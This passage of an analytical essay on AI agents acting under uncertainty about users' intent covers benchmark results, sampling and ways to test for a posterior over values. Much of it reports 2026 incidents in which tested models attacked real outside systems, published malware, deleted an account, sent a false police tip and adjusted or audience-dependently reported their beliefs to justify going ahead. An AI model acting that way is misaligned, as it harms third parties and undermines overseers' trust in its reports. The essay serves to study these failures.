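In the second test, a simulated household robot prepared breakfast for simulated people with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score was the share of preferences that the result satisfied. The table shows results for 12 of the 16 people in each round.

| Assistant | Preferences satisfied | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 0 |
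| ReAct | 36.1% | 2.3 |
| Fine-tuned to ask questions | 44.1% | 9.8 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 22.2 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 51.5% | 2.0 |
| REVOIR, with examples | 58.8% | 2.1 |
| Knows the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

The 58.8% is slightly inflated because the examples in REVOIR's prompt included the preferences of the people it was serving. For people who weren't in the examples, REVOIR satisfied 56.0% of preferences, compared with 42.9% for the fine-tuned assistant, and still asked only about a fifth as many questions.

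The results depended heavily on how REVOIR represented its beliefs. The version in the table gave a separate probability to each of 16 possible preferences, which allows for 65,536 combinations. Another version kept six weighted profiles, each a complete guess at what a person might want. It used the same rule for deciding when to ask, but without examples it satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, no better than ReAct. This is probably because six profiles can't cover enough of what people might want.

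Nguyen-Hien and colleagues didn't test a version of REVOIR that kept the same beliefs but acted on only one intent, either the most likely or one drawn at random. Their results therefore support calculating the value of a question, but don't show how much averaging over intents contributes. In the question-answering test, REVOIR drafted only one answer, after seeing all the intents, and used the average mainly to decide whether to ask a question first.

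The tests also had no equivalent of destroying legal records. The worst score for an outcome was zero, and the only penalties were for long messages and, in the breakfast test, a tiny one for each question. The users were simulated. Nine human annotators judged a sample of the conversations and agreed with the simulated user about whether the final answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases, but they agreed with only 8 of its 18 rejections.

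### When the less convenient reading is the dangerous one

Incidents in 2026 show how an agent can harm outsiders by acting on a single, mistaken reading of its instructions. In September, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents during cybersecurity tests. Each test asked a model to break into a fictional company's system and find secret data. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

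In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used a password leaked by one of those systems to enter a real security company's database. Its written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated, and it clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only about 1% of its steps. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to separate copies of the model, one piece at a time, they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems.

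Anthropic also replayed parts of the transcript and inserted questions. In one replay, Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the estimate to 1–2% or less.

If a full-posterior agent put the probability that its target was real at 5%, it would go ahead only if the harm of attacking a real system were less than 19 times the value of completing the exercise. At 1%, the harm could be up to 99 times that value. Lowering the estimate therefore makes the same action much easier to justify, although the model had received no new evidence about its target. Averaging over both readings offers little protection if the agent adjusts the probabilities to suit its plan.

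Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It found a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, recognised that the company was real, and assumed that the exercise included it. It downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account. When Anthropic later asked what the system was, the model's answers on average gave a 27% chance that it was built for the exercise, 47% that it belonged to a real company taking part by arrangement, and 25% that it belonged to an unrelated company. With a 25% chance of attacking an unrelated company, a full-posterior agent would continue only if finishing the exercise were worth more than a third of the harm, and it's hard to see how a test exercise could be worth that much.

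These models were uncertain mainly about their situation and what they were allowed to do, rather than about whether people want strangers to break into their systems. For example, when an internal Anthropic research model that also attacked outside systems was asked whether it would continue if it knew for certain that a target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 replies. In 210 of those 225, it carried on anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do. A more accurate account of human values would not have corrected the argument that the target was simulated. A full-posterior agent, though, includes doubts about facts, permission and values in the same calculation.

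In replays, Anthropic told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model was then much more likely to stop, and always did so within four turns of finding that its original target had gone offline.

Two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated repeats of the Mythos 5 scenario, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The two later models did so only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated.

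Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests in which the UK AI Security Institute had given Mythos 5 internet access deliberately, rather than through a configuration error. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false homicide tip that included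 the words "I may have information regarding this case." Filling in a form is harmless in an exercise, but a false tip can waste investigators' time or cast suspicion on someone innocent. Anthropic says the cases found so far had minimal impact.

### Random text and sampled values

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so an assistant may delete the files in one run and archive them in another. This behaviour may resemble that of a sampling agent, which draws a value hypothesis each time and acts on it. The model's random choices would match such an agent's in the idealised case where it perfectly predicted what assistants who know each user's intent would do, and those assistants always took the best action, as in Ortega and Braun's derivation.

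Real models depart from this partly because the people whose writing they learned from were often unsure what others wanted. Further training also makes highly rated responses more likely, and these may not be the responses that suit the most users.

Developers can also change how random the choice is with a setting called temperature. Suppose a model gives "delete" a probability of 60% and "archive" 40%. At the standard temperature of 1, it deletes the files 60% of the time. At 0.5 it deletes them 69% of the time, and at 0 it always does. Changing the temperature adds no evidence about what the user wants, so a posterior over the user's intents should stay the same.

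An agent can also spread its posterior over several intents without any randomness in its text. In the question-answering test, REVOIR ran at temperature 0 and gave weight to as many as five intents. A model that is certain of a user's intent may still phrase its reply differently each time. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that the probabilities a model assigns to text are often sensitive to typos and length, which is one reason they had the model rate each intent instead.

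A sampling agent acts on one hypothesis until it draws another, but a language model's choices may vary for other reasons. In the original run, the internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in 5.5% of replays. If each further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 200 actions about two-thirds of the time, but if its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

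Language models also respond to their own earlier text. Ortega and Braun's sampling agent avoids treating its past actions as evidence about what people want, but a language model isn't guaranteed to do the same. Anthropic tested reminders that only the systems named in the task were in scope. A reminder stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when placed immediately before the model's next turn, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came in between. Those turns seem to have weakened the reminder, even though they gave the model no permission to continue.

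### How to test for a posterior over values

One test is whether a model's probabilities are consistent over time. If the model has a posterior, its current probability for a hypothesis must equal the probability it expects, on average, to assign after the next piece of evidence. This is called the martingale property.

Suppose the assistant is 60% sure that the user has no use for the files, and is about to ask whether anyone opened them this year. It expects "no" with probability 0.75, which would raise its confidence to 72%, and "yes" with probability 0.25, which would lower it to 24%. The average is 0.75 × 72% + 0.25 × 24% = 60%, which matches its current confidence, as it should. If the replies would instead leave it 80% and 40% sure, the average would be 70%, and its beliefs would be inconsistent.

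*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested this property in language models that predict new data from examples in a prompt. It found violations, and the models' uncertainty didn't shrink with more data as Bayesian learning requires. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) notes that those experiments used synthetic and toy tasks, and proposes a way to stabilise a model's predictions so that they imply a posterior. But that posterior is over whatever the model is predicting, which need not be what a user wants, and the model need not use it to choose actions.

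An experimenter could test for that connection by changing the consequences but not the evidence. In the simpler shared-drive case, there is a 90% chance that the user has no use for the files and a 10% chance that they are legal records. Deleting scores 10 if the user has no use for them and −20 if they are legal records, while archiving scores 6 and 5 in the same two cases.

| Version of the task | Full-posterior agent | Sampling agent | Most-likely-hypothesis agent |
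|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | Deletes | Deletes in 90% of runs | Deletes |
| Deleting legal records scores −200 | Archives | Deletes in 90% of runs | Deletes |
| A recycle bin scores 9 or 4 | Uses the bin | Never uses the bin | Deletes |
| A truthful answer costs 1 | Asks | Never asks | Deletes |

The last row follows from the earlier proof that an agent acting on one sampled hypothesis assigns no value to asking. If a model behaved like one of these agents across many such tasks, regardless of how the experimenter worded them, it would at least be acting as if it followed that agent's rule. If it matched the full-posterior or sampling column, that would be evidence that it also had something like a posterior.

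Anthropic replayed the episode from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious software, varying the evidence that the internet was real. Adding signs that it was real raised the share of replays in which the model said the internet was or might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model still acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time. An agent acting on one sampled hypothesis would have sampled "real" more often and so held back more often, and a full-posterior agent that cared about outsiders should also have become more cautious. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

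Mythos 5's reported beliefs also depended on who might read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of replies when Anthropic described the question as private, compared with 13% otherwise. If a model's reports vary with the audience, asking it for probabilities doesn't reliably show whether it has a posterior.

Opus 4.7 acted less often when given evidence that it lacked permission. It took some action against the real company in about 69% of unedited replays. A registration record showing that the business was years old made almost no difference, since the model already treated the company as real. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate to about 23%, with nearly all of the remaining activity read-only, and a direct instruction from the user cut it to zero. The model's reasoning raised the question of permission unprompted in only 1.5% of replays.
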